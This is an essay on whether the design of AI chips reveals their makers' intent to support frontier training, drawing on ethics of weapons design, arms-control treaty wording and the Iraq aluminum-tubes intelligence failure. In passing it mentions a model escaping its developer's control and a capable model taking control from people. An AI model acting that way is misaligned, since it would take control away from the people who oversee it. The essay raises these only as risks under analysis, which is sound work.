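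Nvidia now also sells hardware that makes sense only for inference. In March 2026, it added the Groq 3 LPX, a chip it calls "The Low-Latency Inference Accelerator", to the Vera Rubin platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the NVL72 rack handles training and the main part of inference, while a separate rack of Groq chips speeds up decoding. Nvidia projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters. Another rack stores the working data that models keep about long conversations, so the GPUs don't have to recompute it.

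A developer that only did pre-training would have no use for the Groq chips, because nobody is waiting for the next token during pre-training. Nvidia advertises the NVL72 alongside these chips, which are an add-on for faster answers, but the rack also keeps training features that Nvidia could have left out of a design purely for inference. This suggests that Nvidia still expects the NVL72 to do both training and inference.

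### Which features point to training

| Feature | Training | Inference | Scientific simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores for 16-bit numbers | Needs them | Needs them | Some problems benefit |
| E4M3 numbers | Benefits | Benefits | Only for emulation |
| E5M2 numbers | Benefits, for gradients | Little use | Little use |
| 4-bit numbers | Increasingly benefits | Benefits | Little use |
| Fast exponentials for attention | Benefits | Benefits, especially with long texts | Little use |
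| Fast memory | Benefits | Needs it | Needs it |
| NVLink among a few GPUs | Needs it for large models | Needs it for large models | Benefits |
| NVLink among 72 GPUs | Benefits | Benefits, especially mixture-of-experts models | Some problems benefit |
| Fast network among thousands of GPUs | Needs it for frontier models | Little use for a single model | Needs it for the largest simulations |
| Power smoothing | Benefits | Benefits less | Benefits the largest simulations |
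| Native 64-bit circuits | No use | No use | Usually needs them |
| Groq 3 LPX | No use in pre-training | Benefits | No use |

Tensor cores, short number formats, fast exponentials and 72-GPU racks all suggest that hardware was designed for neural networks, but most of them help inference at least as much as training. It is therefore hard to tell from these features alone whether the designers expected customers to train the networks or run them.

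Only a few features specifically favor large-scale training. The E5M2 number format is one, but it is a minor addition to circuits that inference also uses. Power smoothing and a fast network between racks are clearer examples, because hardly anything except frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips to work in sync. Both are part of the system around the chip, as is the network of Google's TPU 8t.

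Nvidia's product range supports this distinction. The company sells the Vera Rubin NVL4, which links only four GPUs, for simulations and AI in science. It projects that the NVL4 will run fluid dynamics and oil exploration software three to four times as fast as the GH200. Nvidia (2026) says that one rack built for science can perform five quadrillion native 64-bit operations a second, which implies about 150 Rubin GPUs, and it names Los Alamos National Laboratory among the buyers. Nvidia puts the same GPUs into the NVL72 and advertises them for frontier pretraining, so an engineer could not tell from a GPU alone which job it had been used for.

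## From a product's design to its maker's intention

A chip's features support some conclusions about what its supplier wanted, but suppliers and critics disagree about how far those conclusions can go. A suitcase with a false bottom is a simpler example. It costs more than an ordinary suitcase and holds fewer clothes, so anyone who examines it will conclude that its maker wanted to help people hide things. But they can't tell from the design whether the maker was thinking of travelers hiding jewelry from thieves or smugglers hiding drugs from customs officers.

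### Where purposes come from

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Jai Galliott and John Forge disagree about whether anyone should design weapons. Forge, a philosopher of science at Sydney University, thinks nobody should. Galliott, who has worked for military forces, thinks responsible designers sometimes have a duty to design them. Both use a distinction that Forge drew in an earlier book.

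An artifact's primary purpose is what its designer designs it to do. For an assault rifle, that is to kill or injure people. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one. Soldiers can stop an incident by threatening to fire, for example, but only because rifles kill. A secondary purpose has nothing to do with the design, as when someone cheers up a barrack room by putting a flower in a rifle's barrel.

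Forge holds that designers are always responsible for a product's primary purpose, but not for secondary ones. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, Forge doesn't blame the truck's designer, because trucks are for hauling goods. Even a weapon's designer isn't responsible for every killing done with it. German death squads carried a rifle that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898 when they murdered at least a million people in the Soviet Union. Forge thinks nobody could hold Mauser responsible for those murders, though he was responsible for providing a means to kill.

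A dangerous AI model differs from the truck in the crowd, though suppliers would presumably like to compare the two. The terrorist doesn't need anything that makes the truck good at hauling goods, whereas a developer who trains a dangerous frontier model on Google's TPU 8t needs the chip to do exactly what Google designed it to do. In that respect the model is more like a derivative purpose. But if a model escapes its developer's control, the escape isn't a derivative purpose, because nobody wanted it. Forge's categories cover how people use a thing, but not the accidents that follow from that use.

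In an earlier article, *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge took the broader view that engineers are responsible for the uses people can make of the tools they design. If so, the general-purpose defense fails, because people can use accelerators for frontier training whatever the designers intended. Taken literally, though, this view would also make the truck's designer responsible for the terrorist attack.

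Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two Dutch philosophers of technology, have a similar theory about values. They think an artifact embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and using it does serve the value because it was designed to. A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers built it to keep out floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A pacemaker that doesn't work properly doesn't embody well-being, even though its designers intended it to serve that value.

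This theory supports critics of the suppliers less than they might hope. The TPU 8t may embody something like speed in developing AI models. But even if frontier training is as dangerous as Paul Christiano fears, the chip would embody danger only if Google had designed it for danger.

Van de Poel also discusses a recommendation system that keeps showing people opinions like their own, although its designers only wanted to serve customers. He doesn't think the system embodies a bad value, but he argues that once such harm keeps occurring, the designers must redesign the system even if they don't intend the harm. A chip supplier could acquire a similar duty. That duty would depend on what the supplier had learned about the effects of its chips, so it would apply to the maker of a games chip too.

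Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, denies that artifacts contain values. He accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but he thinks the values stay in the people. In his view, values motivate people to act, and nobody can find one by examining an object, just as someone who takes a TPU apart will find multipliers, memory and wires but no values.

Pitt's view does little for the suppliers, though it may sound like their position. If values are in people, we have to ask what the chip's designers wanted as well as what its users wanted. The general-purpose defense includes a claim about what the designers wanted, and Pitt's view gives no reason to believe it. The dispute between Pitt and his opponents therefore matters less here than it first seems, because we have to ask whether the chip is evidence of its designers' purpose whether or not that purpose is somehow in the chip.

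### Three conditions for inferring a purpose

It is difficult to infer a designer's intentions from an object. A designer might choose a wooden handle because wood is cheap, local, smooth to the touch or fashionable, and the finished handle would look the same in each case. One way to deal with this is inference to the best explanation, in which we list the possible reasons for a feature and prefer the one that best accounts for it.

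A feature is evidence of a purpose to the extent that it is costly, useless for other purposes, and chosen over an available alternative. The false bottom meets all three conditions. It adds expense and takes up room, it doesn't help carry clothes, and the maker could have left it out.

Probability theory shows why these conditions matter:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (chance of the feature if the designer had the purpose ÷ chance of the feature if not)

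Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that a company designed a chip for frontier training, or odds of 1 to 4. We then find a feature that 80% of designers with that purpose would include, but only 10% of other designers would. The odds rise by a factor of eight, to 2 to 1, or a chance of about 67%. If 80% of other designers would also include the feature, the odds stay at 1 to 4.

Designers are unlikely to pay for an expensive feature that serves only a purpose they don't have, so finding one is evidence that they had that purpose. But if there was no alternative, every designer would have had to include the feature, and we could infer nothing about their purpose from it.

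Multiplying the odds again for each further feature can count the same evidence more than once, because features often follow from a single decision. Once Google had decided to link 9,600 chips, for example, it needed suitable cables, cooling and software, so these don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

A fragmentation grenade easily meets the conditions. Its explosive sits inside a metal shell that breaks into small, fast pieces. The shell adds weight that a soldier must carry and throw. In a quarry, the flying metal would be useless and would endanger the crew. The maker could have put the same explosive in a thin casing. It is hard to think of any reason for the shell except to wound people nearby.

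Other cases are less clear because a feature has more than one use. The aluminum tubes Iraq bought, for example, could have served in centrifuges or in rockets. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, describes a technique for turning bacteria into a fine spray. Pest controllers use it to spray a bacterium that kills gypsy moths. It would also work with anthrax, which is very similar, so nobody could tell from the sprayer which bacterium its designer had in mind.

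Forge therefore considers risk as well as intention when deciding what is "dual use". An item qualifies if its primary purpose isn't to be a weapon or to make one, but there is a high enough risk that someone will use it that way. The answer can vary from place to place. He says scissors, for example, are dual use between an airport's security check and its baggage claim. A government could regulate chips on the same basis without accusing their suppliers of anything.

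Training hardware meets the three conditions less well than the grenade does, and some features meet them much better than others.

| Feature | Costly? | Useless for other purposes? | Alternative available? | Purpose it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade's metal shell | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes, a thin casing | Wounding people |
| E5M2 numbers in Nvidia's H100 | Slightly | Mostly | Yes, E4M3 alone for some networks | Training, but not necessarily of large models |
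| Direct links among 72 Nvidia GPUs | Yes | No, since inference needs them too | Yes, groups of eight | Training or running large models |
| Google's Virgo network | Yes | Mostly, except for the largest simulations | Yes, a slower network | Frontier training |

Nvidia's cut in 64-bit arithmetic was costly too, but it points mainly to inference.

Google arranged the TPU 8t's links in its usual torus and used a different layout, Boardfly, for the 8i, so it clearly had a choice. But keeping the torus took no special effort, and a company might do so out of habit. The torus is therefore weaker evidence that Google designed the 8t for training than Boardfly is that it designed the 8i for inference.

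Critics hardly need to infer Google's intention from Virgo's design, because Google has said that it based the network's bandwidth on trillion-parameter training. The network itself supports that explanation, since a company might exaggerate in an announcement but is unlikely to build an expensive network to match the exaggeration.

### One chip, several descriptions

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. These are four true descriptions of a single action. The man intends to turn on the light but not to alert the prowler.

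Google designed the TPU 8t to multiply matrices, to train neural networks and, more specifically, to train frontier models. If critics are right that training these models is dangerous, Google thereby designed a machine that advances a dangerous activity. Critics prefer this last description, while suppliers prefer the earlier ones.

Weapon designers have the same choice of descriptions. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47, told *The Times* in 2006 that he had invented it to protect his country's interests. Forge says in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that Kalashnikov preferred to think of his work as providing the means for liberation rather than the means to kill innocent people, though he accepted that both descriptions were true.

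In *Purposes and Means*, Forge argues that the canonical description of a weapon is "a means to harm". His account of derivative purposes suggests that this is because a rifle can liberate or defend a country only by being able to harm people, but can harm people without doing either. He also denies that any weapon is purely defensive, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles could protect an aggressor from retaliation.

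Suppliers might try to use the same reasoning to argue that a TPU's canonical description is "a machine for multiplying matrices", since everything it does depends on that. But this description explains how a TPU works, not why anyone would want one. Calling a rifle "a machine for moving small pieces of metal quickly" has the same problem, even though a rifle can't harm anyone at a distance without doing that. We should look instead for the most basic description that explains why people would want the product. Nvidia's H100 has several, including training models, running them and simulating the climate. For a large cluster of TPU 8t chips on the Virgo network, the obvious one is training large models.

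That rules out the suppliers' preferred description for some products, but it doesn't establish the critics'. A useful test is whether the designers would consider the product a failure if the thing described didn't happen. A TPU 8t that multiplied matrices wrongly would be a failure, and so would one that couldn't train frontier models efficiently, given how Google advertised it. If the models were no better than last year's, the labs would be disappointed and might buy fewer chips. But if the models were highly capable and never harmed anyone, Google would be delighted. By contrast, a grenade that exploded beside an enemy soldier and left him unhurt would have failed.

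A chip's design can therefore be evidence that its maker intended to help produce a capable model, but not that it intended the model to be dangerous. Unlike the grenade, whose function is to harm, the training chip functions to help produce a capable model, and any danger from that model is a further effect. None of the three conditions can show an intention to harm, because a chip for training a safe frontier model would have the same circuits as a chip for training a catastrophic one. A designer hoping for disaster would add no feature that a well-meaning designer would leave out. A careful designer might add something, such as a way to detect very large training runs. Leaving it out could show that the supplier didn't care much about the danger, but not that it wanted harm.

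A supplier can aim at a capability without aiming at the danger it creates, just as a knife maker can aim at sharpness without aiming at wounds. This is true even when the same capability is both useful and dangerous. A model that can find security flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and a model able to do most human work might be able to take control from people. But this close connection makes it harder for the supplier to say that it didn't foresee the danger.

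A weapon's design can also leave its maker's purpose unclear. According to Forge, the physicist Leo Szilard pushed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one, and he wanted to deter or prevent its use. By the time the first bombs were nearly ready, it was clear that Germany had no bomb program, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. Nobody could tell from the bombs' design whether their makers had wanted to deter Germany or destroy Hiroshima. But either purpose required the power to kill huge numbers of people, so the makers needed a justification in both cases. The maker of a training chip needs no comparable justification until someone shows that the training is dangerous.

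### Aiming at a dangerous activity

Critics can accept all this, because they don't accuse suppliers of wanting a disaster. They think it is wrong enough to aim at an activity that one knows to be dangerous. Forge's "means principle", a version of this idea, holds that knowingly providing the means to harm is wrong unless the harm is justified. Forge applies it to a weapons researcher who protests that she only does experiments and calculations and that nobody gets hurt in her laboratory.

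The critics' principle is too broad. Engineers who design racing cars know that racing is dangerous and want people to race the cars. Hardly anyone thinks the engineers do wrong, because the drivers have accepted the risk and the organizers do a lot to protect spectators. But a company that designed a car for illegal races on public streets would deserve blame even if it hoped nobody would crash, because other people on the street hadn't agreed to the risk.

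So the principle should be that it is wrong to aim at an activity that one knows will expose other people to serious and unjustified risk. Frontier training fits this description if Christiano is right, since most of the people at risk have never agreed to it, but not if Yann LeCun is right. The design of a chip can show that its supplier was aiming at frontier training, but whether that training exposes other people to such a risk depends on evidence about AI.

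The supplier would also have to know about the risk, or have ignored good evidence of it. This is much the same test as for knowledge-based complicity, so critics might wonder why they should consider purpose at all.

A product's purpose still matters. An ordinary carmaker may know that some of its customers race on public streets, but the street-racing company has designed its cars to make those races faster. It can't say that the races are an unwelcome side effect of a business meant for commuters, or that it would be happy to see them stop. Similarly, a company that designs a chip for frontier training may not want a catastrophe, but it does want the training that critics think could cause one.

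The supplier could also argue that the risk is justified. Galliott and Forge disagree about how strong that justification must be. Forge thinks that providing a means to harm is justified only if doing so prevents at least as much harm. By that standard, the hope of new medicines might count in favor of frontier training, but the convenience of a better chatbot wouldn't. Galliott finds this standard too strict. He points out that cars kill people, and that we regulate their design and their drivers but don't stop anyone from designing new ones.

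Forge thinks a weapon's designer can never pass his test, because other people can copy the design and use it anywhere. He considers the Soviet Union justified in building T-34 tanks to fight the Nazis, but it later used the same design to put down uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. This argument applies less well to chip suppliers, because very few companies can manufacture an advanced chip. A supplier that sees its chips misused can stop making them, whereas Kalashnikov couldn't stop production of his rifle, which at least ten countries were making. A trained model is a computer file, so it is easier to copy than a rifle, and Forge's argument is more worrying for the labs that train models than for the companies that sell them chips.

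### Whose intention counts in a company

Kalashnikov's intentions are fairly easy to discuss because he was one man, whereas a modern chip is the work of many people. Radder (2009) writes that a technology's function can depend on the intentions of policy makers, financiers, designers, manufacturers or users. He sees no principled difference between a "proper" function, which the designers intended, and an "improper" one, which someone else intended. That seems right about functions. Nvidia's gaming cards worked as machines for training neural networks in 2012, even though Nvidia had intended them for games. But to decide whether to blame Nvidia, we need to know what it intended, and a user's intentions don't settle that.

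People in the same company may also want different things. Suppose three executives have to approve an expensive network for linking chips. One hopes to sell it to frontier labs, another hopes to sell it to climate scientists, and the third wants it for the company's own search engine. All three vote in favor, so the company has clearly decided to build the network. But no purpose has majority support, so we can't determine the company's purpose by counting how many executives favor each one.

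The philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own, which come from its decision-making procedures. On this approach, the company's purpose is the one in the plan that its executives approved and its engineers followed. If that plan sets the network's bandwidth based on what a trillion-parameter training run requires, the company intended to support such runs. The climate enthusiast's private hopes don't change that, though her plans would count too if the engineers had also designed for climate models.

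This lets us rank the evidence. The engineers who chose a specification usually know why, and the best record of their reasons may be the list of jobs on which they tested rival designs. If they rejected a cheaper network because it slowed frontier training, that is strong evidence of the company's purpose. Executives' statements matter because executives can approve or overrule the engineers' plan, but many such statements are too general to explain a design choice. Nvidia's description of its products as "intended for socially beneficial purposes" may be sincere, but it would not help an engineer choose between two circuits.

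Marketers usually know less than engineers about why a product was designed as it was, but they can give it a new purpose. The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas treat an artifact as a physical object together with a "use plan" for achieving some goal with it. Google changed the use plan for the TPU 8t's silicon when it offered that silicon as the 8tx for confidential inference. Similarly, a supplier might design a chip for many uses and later publish instructions for training frontier models on it. The instructions wouldn't show what the designers had wanted, but the company would have made frontier training one of the chip's purposes from then on.

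The people who work at a company don't necessarily share its purpose. Galliott and Forge touch on this when Galliott complains that Forge leaves no room for degrees of responsibility. Galliott thinks degrees suit modern weapons better, since many people design them together. Forge replies that blame comes in degrees but responsibility doesn't. An engineer who designed the power supply for a training system may have known little about the customers and had no say in choosing them. Even if frontier training is reckless, she deserves much less blame than the executive who decided to build the system for it.

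## How arms treaties use design purpose

Governments negotiating arms treaties face much the same difficulty as anyone judging a chip, because the objects they want to ban often resemble objects they want to keep. A laser that measures the distance to a tank can also burn a retina, and phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Whether an object is banned depends on its design purpose under some treaties and on its holder's intentions under others. The main treaty on nuclear weapons has a separate rule for equipment that produces dangerous nuclear material.

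### Lasers, mines and fire

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of" a weapon's combat functions. Without the "one of" wording, a manufacturer could add a rangefinder to a blinding weapon and avoid the ban by selling it as a multipurpose device.

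The protocol doesn't cover blinding that is incidental to a laser's legitimate military use. If a tank crew aims a rangefinder at an enemy vehicle and blinds a soldier who happens to be looking, the crew hasn't broken the ban. States must take feasible precautions against such accidents, including by training their troops. The ban also protects only the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, so it wouldn't cover a weapon designed to blind people looking through binoculars.

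This narrow wording probably made agreement possible. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the United States had opposed any such protocol nine months earlier because it thought the difficulties it would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed the humanitarian benefits. The final text still allows lasers that disable an enemy's optical sensors.

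The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 also relies on design. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so the ban does not cover a mine that needs the weight of a vehicle to set it off. This is true even if the mine has an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine and is likely to kill whoever is trying to clear it.

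A 1996 treaty defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Negotiators dropped "primarily" from the 1997 convention so that a government couldn't keep an anti-personnel mine by arguing that its main targets were vehicles. Governments still disagree about whether the convention covers vehicle mines with tripwires or other sensitive fuses that a person can trigger.

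A test based only on design can also miss modified weapons. A soldier might refit a vehicle mine so that a footstep sets it off, which its designers never planned. Canada's law on the convention deals with this by covering mines that are "designed, altered or intended" to explode in response to a person.

The incendiary-weapons protocol of 1980 restricts the use of weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and it bans dropping them from aircraft on military targets in towns. It exempts munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke shells and flares.

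The exemption matters most for white phosphorus, which catches fire in air and gives off thick white smoke that armies use to hide their movements. Its fragments can also burn through flesh to the bone, and wounds can reignite when a doctor removes the dressing. But a shell whose primary purpose is to make smoke isn't an incendiary weapon under the protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening Humanitarian Protections Protocol III Incendiary Weapons* (2011) criticizes this definition as too narrow because it leaves out munitions that cause cruel injuries. In *The CCW should review Protocol III to better protect civilians*, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, calls for a definition based on weapons' effects rather than "simply their design".

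A definition based on effects would have its own problems, since ordinary high explosives also start fires and governments would have to decide how much burning is too much. But Article 36's *Challenging incendiary weapons* makes another point that is harder to answer, which is that the protocol doesn't cover weapons that cause fires when nobody claims that fire is their main purpose. A government or manufacturer can therefore influence how the law treats a weapon by how it describes it.

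### "Of a nature to cause" and "calculated to cause"

The choice between effects and design is older than any of these treaties. In the usual English translation, the 1899 Hague Regulations on land warfare prohibit weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury", while the 1907 version prohibits those "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering".

"Of a nature to cause" describes the weapon, and "calculated to cause" seems to describe the maker's intent. Suppose an engineer designs a bullet to pierce armor, but it also tumbles inside the body and causes severe wounds that serve no military purpose. The bullet is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, even though the engineer didn't intend it to.

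The difference came from the translators. The official French text of both versions uses the same phrase, *propres à causer des maux superflus*, or roughly "apt to cause superfluous harm". In older legal English, "calculated to" could also mean "likely to". In 1977 the governments that updated the rule went back to "of a nature to cause", so the modern version doesn't depend on what the weapon's designer wanted.

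### Chemicals and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 classifies toxic chemicals by intended use rather than design, because the same chemical can have both civilian and military uses. Phosgene, for example, can be used to make plastics or to fill artillery shells. According to the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

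Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Despite the similar name, it has almost the opposite effect from the general-purpose defense. A person who stores phosgene to gas a village can't excuse it by pointing out that phosgene has many harmless uses, or that the factory made it for plastics. The criterion is "general" because it applies to all toxic chemicals, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The convention also lists specific chemicals for inspections, but these lists don't limit the definition.

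Because a government can lie about its intentions, inspectors can check its stated purpose against the quantity of a chemical it holds. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but no testing program could use ten tonnes. Inspectors who find that much don't need to know the director's intentions. The type of chemical also matters, because no site has a normal use for a large stock of nerve agent, as a waterworks does for chlorine.

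The same article switches to a design test for munitions. A shell or bomb is a chemical weapon if it is "specifically designed" to harm people through the toxic properties of the chemicals it releases. This test suits munitions because a shell built to spread liquid droplets differs visibly from one built to throw fragments. An ordinary chlorine cylinder that a helicopter crew drops on a town isn't specifically designed to cause such harm, but the crew still has a chemical weapon because the convention covers the chemical and the munition separately.

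The convention combines the two approaches for factories. A chemical weapons production facility is one "designed, constructed or used" to make such chemicals at any time since 1946. A plant designed to make pesticides counts if its owner makes nerve agent there, and a plant designed to make nerve agent counts even if it never opened. The convention makes exceptions for very small plants and for factories where a listed chemical is an unavoidable by-product that makes up no more than 3% of the output.

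The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar structure, but its rule for germs and toxins doesn't mention intention. Article I bans holding them in types and quantities that "have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so even a government with good intentions must be able to justify what it has. For equipment, the article again uses design, covering means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". Any anthrax in Forge's pest-control sprayer would be covered, but the sprayer itself would be covered only if somebody had designed it for attacks.

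### Equipment "especially designed or prepared"

Even to critics who think frontier models are dangerous, a training chip is at most equipment for making them, not a weapon itself. The closest parallel in treaty law is therefore the rule on equipment for making nuclear material.

Article III.2 of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the supply of equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. A state may not supply these items to a country without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor the nuclear material involved. The word "prepared" extends the rule to ordinary equipment that someone has adapted for one of these purposes.

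The treaty doesn't define the phrase. Fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to work out what it meant, under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. The Zangger Committee (2026) explains that its members produced a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers an inspection requirement. The committee has 39 members today. Its decisions aren't legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

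The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, gives the current list in its *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). Most entries combine the treaty's phrase with measurements. One covers the rotor tube of a gas centrifuge, a thin-walled cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall, leaving the gas at the center slightly richer in uranium-235. A tube is on the list if it is especially designed or prepared for this, has a diameter of 75 to 650 millimeters and a wall no thicker than 12 millimeters, and is made of a suitably strong material, such as an aluminum alloy with a tensile strength of at least 0.46 gigapascals.

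The measurements narrow the category, but they don't replace the judgment about design. In November 2025 the committee deleted an entry for infrared analyzers. Plants that make heavy water, which some reactors need, use these instruments, but the committee concluded they aren't especially designed or prepared for such plants.

The rule is different for heavy water itself and for very pure graphite. Both can slow the neutrons in a reactor, and both have other industrial uses. The list covers a shipment only if it is for a reactor, so a government has to determine its purpose. This is close to the chemical convention's approach, which suits materials that look the same whatever they are for. Under the list, quantity can also be evidence of purpose. Some centrifuge parts are easy to make from common materials, but a plant needs so many of them that a large order can be "an important indication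 of end use".

A rule based on design had a serious gap, and one state exploited it. A second group of exporting countries, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, describes the case in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). By the early 1990s it was clear that one party to the treaty had been buying industrial equipment that no list covered and using it to build trigger-list items for a secret weapons program. The country was Iraq, though the document doesn't name it.

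In 1992 the group responded with a second list, covering dual-use items that have ordinary industrial uses but could contribute significantly to a nuclear weapon. Its entries are technical descriptions that apply regardless of what an item was designed for. In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule for items on neither list that are or may be intended for a weapons program. The group's first controls were based on design purpose, but it found that it also needed to control items by capability and intended use.

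### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Intelligence analysts faced a much harder problem in March 2001, ten years after Iraq's secret program came to light. They learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes made of an aluminum alloy called 7075-T6, and they were able to examine samples after a shipment was seized on its way there. The tubes were 81 millimeters across, with walls about 3.3 millimeters thick, and the alloy has a strength of about 0.57 gigapascals. By the numbers in today's trigger list, they could be centrifuge rotors.

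The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The WMD Commission, an official inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, later reconstructed the agency's reasoning in its *Case Study* (2005). The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that the tubes' alloy, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances all far exceeded what any non-nuclear use would require. Tolerances are the permitted errors in a part's measurements. Centrifuge rotors need very small ones because an unbalanced rotor tears itself apart. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed that the tubes were poor choices for rockets.

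Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, disagreed. They accepted that someone could turn the tubes into centrifuges, but they thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. They believed Iraq wanted them for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that it already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA also thought rockets were the more likely use.

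The CIA had a contractor spin a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and it survived. At that rate, the surface of a tube 81 millimeters wide moves at about 254 meters a second, below the speed of around 300 or more that the trigger list gives for centrifuges. In a later test at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the surface speed would have been about 382 meters a second, but the CIA and the Department of Energy disagreed about whether the tube had passed. The tests could show only what the tubes were able to do.

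In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate, a summary of U.S. intelligence agencies' views for senior officials, reported that most agencies considered the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded five months later. Investigators searched the country and found no sign that Iraq had meant the tubes for centrifuges or had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

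The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* quotes the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 conclusion that the information available before the war had indicated "an Iraqi conventional rocket program and not a nuclear program". The WMD Commission agreed the next year, describing the question as largely a technical one whose answer was "known or knowable" at the time.

The most important fact was that the tubes exactly matched those of the Nasser 81 rocket. They had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as the tubes Iraq had used in 1996. Iraq had declared its use of that alloy to inspectors, and the Department of Energy had published the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts told the commission they hadn't known those dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied,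 but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

The analysts were right to look for features that were expensive and useless for anything except centrifuges, but they got the facts wrong.

| Feature of the tubes | Why analysts thought it pointed to centrifuges | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 alloy | Stronger than a rocket needs | Fourteen other countries used it in rockets |
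| Thick walls | Wrong for a rocket | Identical to Iraq's own rocket, and thick for a centrifuge |
| Tight tolerances | Excessive for a rocket | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | High, so the purchase had priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the tight tolerances |
| Number ordered | Enough for a weapons program | Enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking the bomb had run |

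The last row shows how quantity can be evidence. By the Department of Energy's figures, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inefficient centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy about ten times that many tubes. Such a large order makes much more sense for rockets, which an army fires and has to replace.

The analysts also gave too much weight to the fact that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. Everyone agreed on this, and many at the CIA treated that agreement as support for their view of Iraq's purpose. They needed to compare how likely Iraq would have been to order exactly these tubes for each purpose.

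Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, or odds of 4 to 1. If Iraq wanted rocket tubes, there might be a 90% chance that it would order the dimensions of its existing rocket. If it wanted centrifuges, the chance of ordering those dimensions might be 2%. A match is then 45 times as likely if the tubes are for rockets, so finding one changes the odds to about 11 to 1 in favor of rockets. These percentages are invented, but rockets would remain the more likely use even if the percentages changed a lot.

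A suspicious analyst could reply that Iraq had copied the rocket's dimensions as a cover. The CIA called the rocket explanation a probable "cover story". If the analyst is so sure of this that he puts the chance of a match at 90% for centrifuges, the same as for rockets, the match should leave his odds at 4 to 1. Yet the commission found that analysts had treated evidence for rockets as proof of Iraqi deception, and so as further support for centrifuges. The head of Iraq's old enrichment program said after the war that such a cover would have been little use, since Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

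The tight tolerances remained puzzling, because Iraq had made the same rockets from cruder tubes. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, some analysts had suggested before the war that unskilled engineers would copy a foreign design as exactly as they could, because they wouldn't know which details mattered. Postwar investigators similarly found that the Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. The official in charge demanded quick results, and the engineers, who were afraid of him, made the changes partly to look as if they were doing something.

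An expensive feature may serve no technical purpose. Inferring a purpose from a specification means assuming that the designers knew what they were doing and were free to do it. That assumption is safer for Google's engineers than for Iraq's, but chip companies also have executives who rush their engineers and feel obliged to match competitors' features.

A government could have stopped the shipment without settling whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers aluminum tubes of this strength if they are more than 75 millimeters wide, whatever their intended use. The dispute about purpose mattered because officials were using the tubes as evidence of what Iraq intended.

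### Chips under the treaty tests

No arms treaty covers AI chips, but these tests could be applied to frontier training. The table compares how three kinds of hardware would fare under them, namely a large cluster of Google's TPU 8t chips on the Virgo network, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and ordinary gaming cards that a lab has bought and is using to train a frontier model.

| Test | TPU 8t cluster | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Gaming cards in the lab |
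|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training is the primary purpose of the design (as for incendiary weapons) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| It is one purpose of the design (as for lasers) | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Especially designed or prepared" for it (as for nuclear equipment) | Yes | Arguable, since the rack is also for inference | Only if someone has adapted them |
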